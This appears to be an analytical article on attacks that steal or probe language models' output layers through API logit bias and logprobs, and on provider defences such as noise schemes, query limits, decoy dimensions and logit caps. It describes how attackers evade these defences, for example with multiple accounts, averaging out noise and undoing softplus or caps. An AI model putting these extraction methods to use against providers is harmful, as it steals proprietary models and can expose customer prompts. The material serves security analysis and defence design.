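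The chat reference warns that support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which generate hidden intermediate text before they answer. GPT-6 Astra is one of these. According to *GPT-6 Astra の概要*, a Japanese-language overview by the vendor CometAPI, OpenAI advises developers to remove the temperature and top logprobs settings because Astra does not support them. Another vendor, EvoLink, also lists temperature and logprobs as rejected.

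A reasoning model would be harder to attack even if it accepted a logit bias. Its hidden reasoning can differ each time, so it may reach the first visible token with different hidden vectors on two identical requests. The attacker then can't combine the two answers into one output.

Fixing the temperature at one also makes the attack harder, because the API then returns a biased token only some of the time and the attacker has to estimate how often. Even if the attacker sets the bias so that the API returns the token half the time, estimating the token's logit with a typical error of s takes about 4/s² samples. An error of 0.1 takes 400 samples, compared with about ten queries for a binary search at temperature zero.

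OpenAI is also retiring older models that lack these restrictions. The user who tested logit bias in April 2025 used GPT-4o mini. A copy of OpenAI's *Create chat completion* from earlier in November 2026 lists January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

There is less evidence about other companies. In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had never offered a logit bias and so had not been vulnerable. An undated thread on Google's developer forum, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, describes a request for logprobs from gemini-2.0-flash that Google's API rejected. The request used OpenAI's format, and Google's own format may have different settings.

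### Is OpenAI's API still open to the attack?

Boyle and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the major models no longer accept the queries used in the attack. This appears to conflict with a 2025 paper on the ellipsoid signature, in which Finlayson and colleagues counted OpenAI's APIs as meeting their requirements because users could find any token's logprob with a logit bias.

The two papers describe different methods. Boyle and colleagues mean the fast ones, which read logprobs that the bias has changed. They add in a footnote that something like binary search could still recover all the logits. Finlayson and colleagues cite *Language Model Inversion*, which contains one method of each kind. One compares the top two logprobs, and it stopped working on OpenAI's API in March 2024. The other searches for the bias at which the chosen token changes, and it needs only a bias that still affects the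 choice. Finlayson and colleagues must therefore mean this search or another workaround based on the chosen token. They add that such workarounds gave access to logprobs for only a handful of OpenAI's models.

The slower route would also raise the cost of an attack, because a search needs several queries for each logprob. Their estimate of the number of queries assumes that each query reveals a fixed number of logprobs.

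### Comparing the possible restrictions

The table below compares seven ways to restrict an API. The query counts are for recovering the whole output layer of a model with h = 4,096 and v = 100,000. Under the old design with K = 5, this recovery took 102 million queries.

| Restriction | What it stops | What remains possible | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | All known ways to get a full output from a few logprobs | Counting sampled tokens, with millions of samples per output | Control over the model's choice of words |
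| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Methods that raise a token's logit | Rankings, or the whole layer in about 410 million queries if bans change the logprobs | Making a word more or less likely without banning it |
| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same request | Methods that read biased logprobs | Search using only the chosen token, 1.5 billion queries | Probabilities for a chosen set of answers |
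| Calculate logprobs without the bias | Methods that read biased logprobs | 1.5 billion queries, or 410 million if the API always reports the chosen token's logprob | Probabilities for a chosen set of answers in one request |
| Return fewer logprobs | Very little, if the bias still changes them | 410 million queries with K = 2 | A view of the likely alternatives |
| Limit biased queries per prompt | Attacks on models wider than the limit | Using several accounts, unless the provider counts them together | Frequent use of one prompt with a bias |
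| Detect suspicious queries | Attacks with an obvious pattern | Disguising the queries or spreading them out | Some privacy, and service for customers flagged by mistake |

Both groups of researchers agree that removing logit bias would work as a defense. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias. An attacker could still estimate probabilities by counting sampled tokens, but OpenAI's chat API limits the temperature to 2. At that temperature, a token whose logit is 20 below the highest appears at most once in about 22,000 samples. Estimating its logit with an error of 0.1 would take at least 9 million samples per prompt.

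People use the logit bias setting, which is an argument against removing it. OpenAI's help page, in a copy from July 2026, describes using large biases to block a token or force the model to choose it. Carlini and colleagues list research that uses logit bias to make text follow a required form or to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Providers can now meet some of these needs in another way. For example, OpenAI's chat API can make an answer fit a format that the customer specifies, without the customer changing individual logits. This feature doesn't replace small biases, which make a word slightly more likely.

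Reducing K is much less effective. With K = 2, the reference-token method takes four times as many queries as with K = 5, and the method that uses a bias of −1 works even with K = 1.

### Why a list of banned tokens can still leak

Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of tokens that the model may not use, and say this would prevent their attack. That is true only if banning a token leaves the returned logprobs unchanged.

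Suppose the API removes the banned token before it calculates the probabilities. If the token had probability p, the remaining probabilities added up to 1 − p, and the softmax scales them up so that they add up to one again. The top token's logprob therefore rises from y to

y′ = y − log(1 − p)

The attacker can see both values and solve for p:

p = 1 − exp(y − y′)

In the example, banning "located" raises the logprob of "Paris" from −0.1853 to −0.1700. The formula then correctly gives "located" a probability of 1.5%.

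Banning a token in effect gives it a bias of minus infinity, so an attack that uses bans is a variant of Carlini's attack with a bias of −1. It needs only one logprob and one ban per query, so limiting the length of the ban list wouldn't stop it. Covering the whole layer would take about 410 million queries. Like Carlini's attack, it works poorly on very unlikely tokens.

A provider can prevent this by calculating the logprobs before it removes the banned tokens, or by returning no logprobs when a request contains a ban. The attacker then has only token rankings, which have given only approximate copies of small models' output layers. The same precaution applies to any feature that restricts the model to certain answers, since such a feature bans all the others.

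### Separating logit bias from logprobs

Carlini and colleagues say their attack is ten times cheaper when an attacker can use both settings together, though their measured query rates suggest a factor of about 15.

A provider can reject requests that combine logit bias with logprobs, or accept them but calculate the logprobs without the bias. The second option is more convenient for customers, who can steer the model and still see the unbiased logprobs. But it is weaker if the API always reports the chosen token's logprob, even when that token isn't among the K most likely. An attacker can then use a large enough bias to make the model choose any given token, and each query reveals that token's exact logprob. Recovering the whole layer this way takes 410 million queries, only four times as many as under the old design. To get the full benefit, the provider has to withhold the chosen token's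 logprob when the token falls outside the top K.

Either way, some customers lose a useful feature. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a forum thread from January 2025, a user wanted to sort headlines into categories and see the model's probability for each label, such as "Arts" or "Sports". Before March 2024, the user could have added a bias to the labels to bring them all into the API's list of top tokens. Another user replied that OpenAI seemed to be preventing this to stop people from stealing its models.

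Finlayson and colleagues object that hiding logprobs protects a model only until somebody recovers the output subspace and publishes it. After that, the best search needs about 15,000 queries per output instead of 370,000. A subspace recovered before the provider changed its API also remains valid until the provider changes the output matrix.

### Limiting the number of queries per prompt

Finding the hidden size, h, requires logits for more than h tokens on each prompt. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider limiting how many biased queries a customer can send with the same prompt. If each query reveals five logits and the provider allows 200 queries, an attacker gets at most 1,000 logits per prompt.

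Suppose the model has a hidden size of 4,096. The attacker's matrix has only 1,000 rows, so its rank is 1,000 and its singular values show no drop. The attacker learns only that the hidden size is at least 1,000. Measuring different tokens on other prompts doesn't help, because each new prompt adds 4,096 unknowns and at most 1,000 equations. But if the hidden size is 768, the singular values still drop at 768.

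The limit therefore protects models whose hidden size is at least the number of logits it allows. Carlini and colleagues instead describe it as hiding hidden sizes up to that number.

The limit can also reveal the hidden size. If a provider sets it at h/5 for each model, the attacker only has to repeat one prompt with a bias until the API refuses. A refusal after 819 queries would suggest a hidden size of about 4,095. The provider therefore has to choose a number that doesn't depend on h, such as a single limit for all its models that is low enough for the narrowest one. If the narrowest model had a hidden size of 1,536, like babbage-002, the limit would be 307 queries.

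An attacker can easily evade a per-account query limit by using several accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If each account is allowed 200 queries, five accounts can together collect 5,000 logits for the same prompt, enough to find a hidden size of 4,096. To prevent this, the provider has to count queries across all customers, which requires a shared record of the prompts they have sent.

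Carlini and colleagues warn that such a record could threaten customers' privacy. For example, someone could guess a prompt that a competitor might be using and send it repeatedly. If the limit were 200 queries and the API refused after 150, other people must have sent the same prompt 50 times. Someone could also use up the allowance on purpose to make the competitor's requests fail.

If the API returns logprobs for several generated tokens, the provider would have to count each full text that precedes a generated token, not just each prompt. Different prompts can lead to the same hidden vector. On a model that continues a text, for example, an attacker can send "The capital of France is", or send "The capital of France" and use a bias to force the next token to be "is".

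Honest customers would also reach the limit. A company might send the same instruction with the same bias thousands of times a day, for example to get several versions of a slogan without a banned word.

### Looking for suspicious queries

To recover a whole layer, an attacker sends the same short prompts thousands of times each, applying the logit biases to different tokens until they have covered the vocabulary. Few ordinary applications would do this, so a provider could look for this pattern and suspend the accounts responsible.

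Slowing the attack gives the provider more time to notice it. At 500 queries per second, 102 million queries take about two and a half days. The 1.5 billion queries needed without logprobs take 35 days.

An attacker who knows how the provider detects the attack can try to evade detection by mixing in ordinary requests, varying the order of the tokens and using many accounts. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers have often defeated earlier systems for detecting model stealing, and that a new one would have to improve on them.

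OpenAI's chat API lets developers attach a stable identifier to each of their users, which helps OpenAI find people who break its rules through somebody else's application. This could help in some cases, but the setting is optional and the developer chooses the identifier, so it does little against attackers who use their own accounts.

### Security or accountability

The two groups made almost the same discovery but drew opposite conclusions. Carlini and colleagues wanted providers to design their APIs with security in mind, though they accepted that every restriction would have some downside for customers. They also doubted that providers could hide logits completely in the long run, partly because customers want access to them.

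Finlayson and colleagues considered the leak a feature and saw no need for providers to change their APIs. They argued that customers could use the leak to detect unannounced changes and hold providers to account, and that this benefit outweighed the loss of secrecy.

A provider can't easily block the attack and still allow audits, because both use the same measurements. To check whether an output comes from a particular model, an auditor needs at least h + 2 logprobs from that output, where h is the model's hidden size. A per-prompt limit on logprobs that is low enough to conceal h also prevents this check. The provider can allow audits while blocking the attack only by controlling who gets access, for example by giving full outputs to a trusted auditor and a few logprobs to everyone else. That would require a willing provider or a law, whereas Finlayson's group wanted customers to be able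 to check for themselves.

Where an API returns logprobs, customers can still do a simpler check by saving the top 20 logprobs for a fixed set of prompts and looking for later shifts larger than the usual variation. They can't tell whether the provider has changed a hidden prompt or retrained the whole model. OpenAI's chat API also returned a fingerprint that was meant to show when the system behind a model had changed, but customers had to trust it, and by November 2026 OpenAI had marked it as deprecated.

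Nobody has published a way to recover the rest of a commercial model's weights from its output layer. Later work on prompt inversion has made protecting the privacy of prompts a better reason to restrict logprobs than preventing theft of the layer.

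## Noise and architectural changes as defences

A provider that wants to keep offering logprobs and logit bias can alter the numbers it returns, or the model that produces them, so that the outputs no longer lie in an h-dimensional subspace. In 2026, Boyle and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with noise. They aimed to conceal the hidden size h, a narrower goal than protecting the output matrix W.

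### How much noise hides the hidden size

By Weyl's theorem, noise can't move any singular value by more than the noise's largest singular value. In the earlier example with four tokens and three prompts, the table of logits had singular values of 12, 6 and 0. If the provider adds noise of at most 0.1 to each of the twelve entries, the largest singular value of the noise is at most 0.1 × √12, or about 0.35. The second singular value stays above 5.65 and the third below 0.35, so the attacker still concludes that h = 2. If the noise can be as large as 2, the limit rises to 6.9, and the theorem no longer guarantees a visible drop between the second and third singular values.

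Boyle and colleagues repeated their attack on Mistral-7B, whose hidden size is 4,096, with noise in the logits. For each of 10,000 prompts, they added a fixed amount to a random half of the 32,000 logits. When they added 0.1, the drop in singular values at 4,096 was still clearly visible, and when they added 0.5, the curve still had a bend. When they added 1 or 2, they could no longer identify anything at 4,096. Adding 1 to half the logits gives the same probabilities as adding 0.5 to that half and subtracting 0.5 from the rest. In a matrix of this size, noise of ±0.5 has singular values of up to about 140.

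Carlini and colleagues had earlier measured how noise affects the recovery of W. They added Gaussian noise to the logits they had recovered from GPT-2, ada and babbage, using the same noise whenever a prompt was repeated, and plotted the error in the extracted matrix against the size of the noise. They compared the GPT-2 results with the true matrix, but compared the ada and babbage results with their own noise-free extractions, so the curves for those two models show only the error that the noise added. They also rescaled all the matrices, so the errors aren't comparable with those they published for the main attack. They expected more noise to worsen both the attack and the model's answers, but they measured only the effect on the attack.

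### Why simple schemes fail

The noise has to change from prompt to prompt. If the provider always adds the same vector to the logits, the attacker can subtract it, as with LayerNorm's offset. A fixed vector can change the rank by one, but the attacker can still recover h. Boyle and colleagues write that the rank is unchanged, which is not strictly true.

Multiplying all of a prompt's logits by the same random number doesn't help either. It moves the logits along a line through the origin, and that line lies in the output subspace. In a test on Mistral-7B, multiplying each prompt's logits by a random number between 1 and 11 made the text much worse, but the drop in the singular values stayed at 4,096, the model's hidden dimension.

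If the provider draws fresh noise for every request, the attacker can repeat each prompt k times and average the answers, which makes the noise √k times smaller. When the noise added 2 to a random half of the tokens, the drop reappeared at around 40 repetitions, where averaging had reduced the noise to the equivalent of adding about 0.3.

A provider might instead change only a few logits, but by large amounts. Robust principal component analysis can sometimes undo this. It splits the attacker's matrix into two parts, A + E, and looks for the split that minimises

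(sum of A's singular values) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of E's entries)

where λ is a fixed weight. The first term favours an A with few dimensions and the second an E with few nonzero entries. Candès and colleagues proved in 2011 that this recovers both parts exactly if A's rank is low enough and the changed entries are few and randomly placed.

The method hardly improved the attack on Mistral-7B, succeeding and failing at the same noise settings as the ordinary SVD. The theorem gives little reason to expect a larger improvement. For a 10,000-by-32,000 matrix, it covers ranks up to an unspecified constant times about 93, and Mistral's rank is 4,096. The noise also affected at least 10% of the tokens, and 10% was the most the method could handle in Candès and colleagues' own experiments.

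Boyle and colleagues also tried noise that preserves the ranking of the tokens, since changes in the ranking damage the text most. For each prompt, they drew 32,000 values from a bell curve and gave the largest to the token with the highest logit, the second largest to the next token, and so on. They then ran the SVD on this noise alone and found a signal at the hidden size. With so many draws, the sorted values are nearly the same every time, so the noise a token receives depends almost entirely on its rank. The noise therefore contains the token ranking, which Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues showed is enough to find h.

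### Softplus followed by secret noise

The scheme that Boyle and colleagues propose, softplus-then-perturb, works as follows:

1. The model calculates the final hidden vector x and the logits z as usual.
2. The provider applies a pseudorandom function with a secret key to x. The result looks random to anyone without the key, but the same x always gives the same result.
3. This result serves as the seed for a vector of noise.
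4. The provider replaces each logit zᵢ by softplus(αzᵢ), where softplus(t) = log(1 + eᵗ) and α is a positive number.
5. It adds the noise and uses the sum in place of the logits.

In the tests, α was a random number between 1 and 4 for each prompt. The best version added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a quarter of the tokens.

The softplus hardly changes large positive numbers and moves negative ones towards zero. With α = 2, the logits of "Paris", "the" and "banana" in the earlier example change from 6, 4 and −3 to 12.00, 8.00 and 0.002. "Paris" is now 4 ahead of "the" instead of 2, so noise is less likely to swap them. Most of the reordering happens among tokens with logits near zero, which the model would rarely output.

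The softplus raises the rank but offers no protection on its own. An attacker who can read the new values can undo it with αz = log(eʸ − 1), where y is the value after the softplus. The unknown α only scales each prompt's logits. The noise is meant to prevent the attacker from undoing the softplus.

The choice of seed matters too. Some watermarking methods seed their noise with the last few tokens of the text. An attacker could then end every prompt with the same tokens, get the same noise each time and cancel it by subtraction. Seeding with the hidden vector prevents this, but only works well if repeating a prompt gives a vector that is identical to the last bit. OpenAI's API gave slightly different answers to identical requests in early 2024. If such differences reached the hidden vector, each would produce entirely new noise, and the attacker could average it away by repeating the prompt.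 Boyle and colleagues suggest seeding with a hash of the whole prompt instead, which avoids this problem.

### Results on Mistral-7B

The researchers measured quality in two ways. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Perplexity measures how predictable Mistral's continuations of 500 news-like texts were to a larger model, Llama 3 8B (lower perplexity is better). The table also shows how much probability moved between tokens, averaged over 10,000 prompts.

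| Change to the logits | MMLU | Perplexity | Probability moved | Attack that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78 | 3.40 | 0% | SVD |
| 2 added to half the tokens | 49.28 | 4.49 | 34% | none |
| Gaussian noise on a quarter | 55.28 | 3.58 | 14% | none |
| Softplus only | 57.78 | 3.26 | 48% | undoing the softplus |
| Softplus, then 1 added to a quarter | 56.67 | 3.35 | 50% | shifting, then undoing the softplus |
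| Softplus, then 1 subtracted from a quarter | 56.87 | 3.39 | 49% | removing the bias, then undoing the softplus |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on a quarter | 56.55 | 3.37 | 50% | none |

The two attacks on constant noise were designed for this scheme. When the provider subtracted 1, many values that the softplus had left near zero ended up near −1. The attacker could therefore read the size of the bias from the lowest value and add it back to the negative entries. When the provider added 1, the attacker shifted each output to a common average, replaced any negative entries with tiny positive ones and undid the softplus. With noise on half the tokens, this gave an estimate of about 3,600, 12% too low. Neither attack worked on Gaussian noise, which changes each affected token by a different amount.

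The loss of 1.2 points on MMLU is small, but these tests are a poor measure of changes in the probabilities. Multiple-choice accuracy depends mainly on which answer scores highest, and Mistral wrote its continuations at a temperature of 0.1, at which it almost always picks the most likely token. The softplus can change the probabilities greatly without changing which token is most likely. Suppose one token has a logit of 10 and the other 31,999 have −10, with α = 1. The first token's probability is 99.99% before the softplus and 41% after it, because the softplus raises all the other logits to about zero. Customers who sample at a temperature of one, or who use the logprobs directly, would get very different results. A provider that adds noise instead of removing logprobs would be trying to keep these same customers.

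Plain noise avoids this drawback but reduces accuracy more. On GPT-2, Gaussian noise on half the tokens raised perplexity from 19.3 to 39.9. Boyle and colleagues report no GPT-2 results for the softplus scheme, so the evidence for it comes from one model.

### What remains unproved

Boyle and colleagues describe their defences as robust to any attack based on principal component analysis and its variants, but their evidence is that the attacks they tried failed. The theorems by Weyl and by Candès and colleagues describe conditions under which an attack succeeds, and neither guarantees that a defence works. The pseudorandom function stops an attacker from predicting the noise, but the noise can still average out.

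An attacker facing plain noise could use a much larger number of different prompts. For each pair of tokens, they calculate the covariance, which measures how the two logits vary together across prompts. The noise on one token is unrelated to the noise on another, so it adds nothing, on average, to the covariance of two different tokens. It adds its variance s² only where a token is paired with itself. With enough prompts, the table of covariances therefore approaches

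WCWᵀ + s²I

where C is the covariance of the hidden vectors and I is the identity matrix. Exactly h of the table's singular values are above s², and all the others equal s², so the drop at h returns. Weak directions take many prompts to find. By the standard theory of random matrices, seeing a direction half as strong takes about 16 times as many.

In their published test, Boyle and colleagues averaged 50 matrices, each built from 10,000 different prompts. This shrinks the differences between prompts as well as the noise, and they suspect that this loss of signal explains why the secret noise survived.

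The softplus makes the covariance attack harder, because it bends the outputs out of the subspace before the noise is added. But it hardly affects tokens whose logits are well above zero. If more than h tokens had such logits on every prompt, the attacker could restrict the attack to those tokens. Adding 20 to every logit leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, but the softplus would do almost nothing after such a shift. A provider would therefore have to fix the level of the logits before applying it.

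Keeping the model's hidden width h secret also doesn't protect the output matrix W in general. An attacker who learns h from a leak, or guesses a common width such as 4,096, can take a noisy matrix of API outputs, keep the h directions with the largest singular values, and get an approximate W from them.

### Decoy dimensions

Instead of covering up the drop, a provider can move it. Carlini and colleagues added columns to GPT-2 Small's output matrix, at right angles to the existing ones, until it had 1,024 columns instead of 768. For each output, they extended the hidden vector with 256 random numbers. If D contains the new columns and g the random numbers, the logits become

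z = Wx + Dg

The new columns added to the output layer were small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged but large enough to look real. With them, the singular values dropped at 1,024 instead of near 768. Adding them needs no retraining, but it adds about 13 million weights to a 124-million-weight model.

Carlini and colleagues don't report trying to detect the decoys, but their version seems easy to detect, because the random numbers change even when the prompt doesn't. In the model with outputs of the form (a, b, −b, −a), the provider could add the decoy column (0.1, 0, 0, 0.1). Suppose the attacker sends the same prompt twice. The true logits are 5, 3, −3 and −5 both times, but the random number is 1 for the first request and −0.5 for the second. The attacker sees (5.1, 3, −3, −4.9) and then (4.95, 3, −3, −5.05). The difference is (0.15, 0, 0, 0.15), which is 1.5 times the decoy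 column.

For GPT-2 Small, a few hundred full outputs for a single prompt would reveal all 256 decoy directions, and the attacker could subtract 256 from 1,024 to get the model's true width of 768. If the API returned only a few logprobs at a time, each request would use different random numbers, and the attacker would have to average repeated answers instead. Averaging would also remove the decoys, since the random numbers have a mean of zero.

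The provider could make g a secret function of the prompt, as in the softplus scheme. The attacker might then compare prompts that produce almost the same hidden vector, such as the same token repeated 100 and 101 times, because the decoy coordinates would change sharply between them while the real ones would barely change.

RMSNorm gives the attacker another way to detect decoys, because it places the real coordinates on a sphere while the decoys can take any value. The outputs therefore lie on a surface like a cylinder, which is a circle extended to any height and whose equation doesn't include the height. An attacker who fitted this surface to the outputs could count the decoys by counting the directions that don't affect its equation. For 1,024 apparent dimensions, this would take about 526,000 outputs and 10¹⁸ steps. The provider could prevent it by scaling the real and decoy coordinates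 together to a fixed length.

### A different output layer

All these measures keep the model's linear output layer. Changing that layer would be a more thorough defence, but few designers have done so. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes a single matrix followed by a softmax as the standard design.

Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the output layer into two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix would expand the hidden vector from h numbers to t, where t is larger than the vocabulary size v, and the second would turn the t numbers into v logits. The logits could then fill the whole v-dimensional space, but the second matrix would have more than v² entries. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, lists a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. With that vocabulary, the second matrix would need about 66 billion weights, while the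 largest Gemma 2 model has 27 billion in total.

A smaller t would be practical. With h = 4,096 and t = 8,192, an attacker would see the singular values drop at 8,192 and could recover the second matrix up to an invertible factor, but would mistake 8,192 for the hidden size.

A provider can also make a model look narrower than it is. To study training, not to hide the model's width, Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each and a hidden size of 4,096, but built W as a product of two matrices with D dimensions between them. The attack would measure D instead of 4,096, because the logits lie in a D-dimensional subspace. Small values of D slowed training. The model with D = 4,096 reached the final loss of the one with D = 32 after about a sixteenth of the training. But halving D from 4,096 to 2,048 lowered the average benchmark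 score by only 0.55 points.

Other designs come from attempts to overcome the softmax bottleneck. Yang and colleagues average several softmaxes, which breaks the linear structure, but according to *The Quantum Shortcut* (2026), using K softmaxes makes the output layer take K times as much computation. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) proposes replacing the softmax's exponential with another function of each logit, but an attacker who knows the function may be able to undo it.

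Even a nonlinear output layer does not fully hide the hidden size h. Godey and Artzi show that the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the hidden vector has rank at most h, whatever the layer does. The outputs therefore lie on a curved surface of at most h dimensions. An attacker could in principle count these dimensions from many outputs very close together, but such outputs are hard to get from an API.

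Godey and Artzi give providers another reason, unrelated to theft, to change the output layer. In the five model families they tested, the low-rank layer removed 95–99% of the gradient's norm before it reached the rest of the network. They call for new designs and note that the earlier nonlinear proposals don't solve this problem.

### Byte-level models

The attack needs a vocabulary larger than the hidden size. A model that writes one byte at a time has a vocabulary of only 256, so with a hidden size of 4,096 its logits can fill all 256 dimensions. The attacker would measure 256 dimensions, or 255 from logprobs, and learn nothing about h or W. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues concluded that such an architecture, which has no softmax bottleneck, would fully prevent their attack, but that it was the most expensive defence because it required training a new model.

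Building a byte-level model now takes less compute. *Bolmo* (2025) describes how to convert existing models to process bytes instead of training byte-level models from scratch. The converted models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, matched or surpassed leading models that use ordinary tokens, and came close to them in speed.

Other comparisons are less favourable to byte-level models. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that their biggest drawback is usually low throughput, because the same text becomes a much longer sequence. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), byte models predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models trained with the same amount of computation. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) found a clear advantage for bytes on tasks about spelling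 and characters, but no clear winner on general benchmarks. Switching to bytes only to hide the hidden size would therefore make little sense, but a provider that switched for other reasons would also gain this protection.

Golowich and colleagues found an approximately low-rank structure across many continuations of a text. This structure might remain even if the limit on single outputs were removed, but it has no sharp drop that would reveal h.

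### Capped logits

Some open models already apply a nonlinear function to their logits. *Gemma 2* gives the formula

y = 30 tanh(z/30)

which keeps every logit between −30 and 30. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses a different curve, 23σ((z + 5)/7.5), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), to make training more stable. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) likewise treats the cap as a way to stop logits from growing during training. None of these designs is meant to keep the output layer secret.

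The cap breaks the linear structure. In the toy model with the output matrix (3, 1, −1), a hidden number of 1 gives logits of almost exactly 3, 1 and −1 after Gemma's cap, but a hidden number of 10 gives 22.8, 9.6 and −9.6 instead of 30, 10 and −10. The outputs therefore lie on a curve instead of a line. The effect is noticeable in the real model too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tests a formula that treats the output layer as approximately linear to predict the effect of changes to the hidden vector. The formula's predictions were typically off by 28% for Gemma 2, compared with 2.1% to 5.6% for models without a cap. Removing the cap eliminated most of the difference.

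But an attacker who can read the capped logits can calculate the original ones:

z = 30 artanh(y/30)

Once the attacker undoes the cap on the logits, the SVD works as before. If the provider keeps the cap's value secret, the attacker can try different values until the drop in the singular values appears. Undoing the cap amplifies rounding errors, but only by a factor of about 1.5 for a logit of 20.

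With logprobs, the attacker has to find the constant that the softmax subtracted before undoing the cap. Centring is no longer enough, because the cap changes a gap of 3 between two logits by a different amount when the higher one is 25 than when it is 5. Still, each prompt has only one unknown constant, and a wrong value would generally push the result out of the h-dimensional subspace, so an attacker with logprobs for many more than h tokens could search for the constants that make the outputs fit. Chen and Gong's method of reading a logit's actual value from rounding could also supply the constants, if the API adds the bias after the cap. A non-exhaustive search found no published test of either approach on a capped model.
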